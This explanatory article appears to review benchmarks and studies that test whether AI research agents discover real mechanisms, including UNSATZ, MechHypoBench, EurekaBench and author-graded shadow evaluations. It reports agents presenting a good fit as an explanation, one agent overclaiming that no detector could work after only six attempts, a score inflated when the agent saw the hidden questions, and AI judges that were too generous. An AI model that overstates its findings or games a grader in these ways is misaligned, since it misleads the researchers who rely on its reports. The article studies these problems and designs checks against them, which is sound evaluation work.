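If an agent has found a real mechanism, the knowledge should help where that mechanism operates but not where it's missing. *UNSATZ* tests this with sets of three worlds. An agent investigates the first world, then a fresh copy investigates a related world in which the same mechanism acts on different variables. A control world is identical to the related one except that another mechanism replaces the shared one. Each fresh copy starts with no program, the program that the first investigation produced, or the true program of the first world.

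| Starting point | Solved the related world | Solved the control world |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 4 of 35 | 1 of 35 |
| The agent's own program | 6 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| The true program | 10 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

An agent's own program helped only if it was correct. In the six studies where the first investigation had succeeded, agents that received its program solved the related world five times, compared with twice for agents that started from nothing. In the 29 studies where it had failed, agents that received its program solved the related world once. Overall, agents with a correct program, whether it was the true program or a correct discovery, solved the related world in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. On the control world, they succeeded in 2 of 42 and 1 of 64 attempts, respectively.

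The control makes it less likely that any well-written program would have helped a fresh agent, for instance by showing it what a good answer looks like. But agents solved the control worlds so rarely that a modest general benefit could have gone unnoticed. The nine models also worked on the same four sets of worlds, so the evidence comes from only four mechanisms.

In the leaf project, the related world might be a different plant with spotted leaves, and the control might be that same plant with a disease that leaves no spots. If the crop rule helps equally on both, that is evidence against the agent's explanation.

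### Explanations written in words

Most explanations aren't programs, so someone has to decide what they predict. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, MechHypoBench, around this step. They wrote mechanisms from published papers in 14 scientific fields as equations. They then took the conditions recorded in unrelated real datasets and used the equations to generate a noisy result for each one. The agent sees part of the data, with disguised labels, and explains in words how the results arise.

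Each withheld question is about the effect of changing one thing. In a chemistry task, for example, the concentration of a reactant might rise while the state of the catalyst, its earlier treatment and the stage of the reaction stay the same. A separate language model reads the agent's explanation and estimates the probability that the result would rise, fall or stay the same. This model is not given the data or the right answer. Xie and colleagues don't use the agent itself, because it could answer from observations that its explanation leaves out.

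They also checked whether this interpreter could be trusted by giving it explanations of known quality:

| Explanation given to the interpreter | Right directions, easy tasks | Right directions, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Best agent (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Mismatched explanation | 38.1% | 39.9% |
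| Blank | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The interpreter clearly distinguishes true explanations from false ones, but an agent that found the true mechanism would still lose 12 to 17 points for describing it in words. A custodian should therefore ask for equations or numbers wherever the agent can give them.

The other models that Xie and colleagues ran in general-purpose agents scored 28–34% on the hard tasks, below the mismatched explanations. Some of this came from missing answers, which counted as blank and affected 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks, depending on the agent. No agent matched the simple baseline on the easy tasks, which the benchmark defines as those where considering one factor at a time gives the right answer 70–90% of the time.

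Counting right directions does not distinguish a cautious wrong answer from a confident one. A second score takes the negative logarithm of the probability the interpreter gave to the right answer. Lower scores are better, with a probability of 90% scoring 0.1 and a probability of 5% scoring 3.0. The mismatched explanations scored worse than blank ones (2.9 against 1.9 on the easy tasks) because they made the interpreter confidently wrong.

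When the researchers gave two of the agents a summary of how the results varied across conditions in the data, their scores rose by 10 points. The summary contained no new observations, so the agents had overlooked evidence they already had.

### Questions that a good explanation should answer

An explanation can predict the right direction and still give a scientist little understanding. For *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with scientists on 26 partly solved problems in fields such as neuroscience, astrophysics and fusion research. Each agent had four hours and a simulator. It submitted a written mechanism, a program that makes predictions from that mechanism, and a log of its experiments.

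The submission received three marks. The constraint check tested whether the mechanism contradicted basic assumptions of the field. The accuracy score came from running the program on withheld data. For the insight score, Geng and colleagues worked with the scientists to write 306 yes-or-no questions, each on whether the mechanism explains or establishes a particular point. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could use the simulator but not change the mechanism, and had to show step by step how the insight followed from the mechanism.

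| | Predictive accuracy | Insight score | Problems with a broken constraint, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 |

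The best agents nearly matched the scientists' accuracy but were far behind on insight. The comparison favors the scientists because the human entry is the field's current progress on each problem and some questions came from that work. An agent gets no credit for a useful finding that no question covers.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to insight in the comparison between agents, which is fairer. Excluding ties, the more accurate of two agents had the lower insight score in 39.9% of comparisons.

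The scientists who read the logs found that agents often treated a good fit as an explanation. In a problem about how a worm searches for food, one agent adjusted the strength of connections between nerve cells until the output matched the target, then presented the result as the mechanism. In a fusion problem, Fable noticed that one result might be an artefact of the simulator's settings but never changed them to check. On the worm problems, agents studied nerve cell activity without testing whether it produced the behavior they were meant to explain.

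The insight questions have to stay hidden from the agent. When Geng and colleagues gave Fable the questions in advance on two problems, the insight part of its score rose by 32.5 points on one and 15.8 on the other.

### How far to trust an automated judge

The judges in *EurekaBench* were probably too generous. Geng and colleagues say that judges may accept a confident conclusion without checking that it follows from the mechanism, and the scientists' reviews suggest that this sometimes happened. A fusion researcher thought Fable's submission was the best they had reviewed, but closer to the work of a master's student than a researcher. The scientists gave only broad opinions on selected submissions, so it is unclear how much lower the scores should be.

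Part of the score also came from the judges' own reasoning. When they could credit only insights that the agent had stated and tested in its own experiments, without using the simulator, Fable's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. The higher score estimates what a capable reader could learn from the mechanism, and the lower one estimates what the agent had worked out for itself.

A custodian who uses an automated judge can borrow the controls from MechHypoBench and give the judge a known good explanation, a blank one and one from a different problem. If the judge gives the mismatched explanation high marks, it is responding to writing style. It also helps to have an expert score a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, and to use judges from more than one company in case one favors its own style.

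### What simulated worlds leave out

Every *UNSATZ* world is a program in the same small language that the agents use for their answers, so an agent can always write down the true explanation. Ji and colleagues also keep a world only if its true program passes the hidden tests when fitted to data that can be collected within the budget. Neither condition is guaranteed in nature. A real microbe population may depend on something the language has no term for, and the experiments possible within the budget may never reveal it.

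In a simulation, the custodian can also easily run exactly the intended experiment. Holding one population fixed for an hour takes a line of code, but in a laboratory it might mean repeatedly filtering out microbes and disturbing the other populations. If a prediction fails in the laboratory, the explanation might be wrong or the filtering might have caused the failure.

*EurekaBench* uses simulators that scientists built for research, which brings it closer to real problems. But an agent that explains a simulated worm has explained the scientists' model of the worm. If the model leaves out a chemical signal that matters in the animal, so will every withheld simulation. MechHypoBench takes its conditions from real data but computes the results from the researchers' equations, which may be simpler than whatever produced the original measurements.

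### Asking people who already studied the question

In real research, no file contains the true mechanism, but someone may have studied the same question and not yet published the results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used two such cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Both were papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave an agent the main research question from each paper and asked the paper's own authors to grade the agent's answer as conference reviewers. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the question.

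One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables was built to handle. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and graphics processors for experiments.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the tables paper scored 1. The agents did all the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments and began with ideas similar to the authors' own. They then dropped their best ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

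The paper on tables shows how an explanation can go beyond its evidence. The agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and argued that no signal inside the model could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who graded it, called this "a huge leap". A single working detector would refute the claim, so supporting it required a much wider search than six attempts.

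Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. In the personas project, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The agents gave up attractive claims that their tests contradicted, but the tests were too weak to justify the replacement claims.

AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the authors later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but one outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. AI reviewers may still be poor at judging quality, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

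*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) relies on a small sample of two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Several of the researchers had argued publicly that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely. They disclosed this, published their logs and reviews where they could, and say they would like to add people who disagree with them to the core team. They also repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent, which used real shifted data but made many of the same mistakes. Stronger models have come out since, and the researchers plan to test more of them on more papers.

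A shadow evaluation grades a whole paper, so a low mark may reflect bad writing or a dull question as well as a wrong explanation. To test only a mechanism claim, the custodian could ask the authors to pick several unpublished experiments, including some that had surprised them, and describe the set-ups without the results. The custodian would freeze the agent's explanation, work out what it predicts for each experiment, and compare the predictions with the authors' results. Even if the authors' own explanation is wrong, their measurements could still contradict the agent's explanation.
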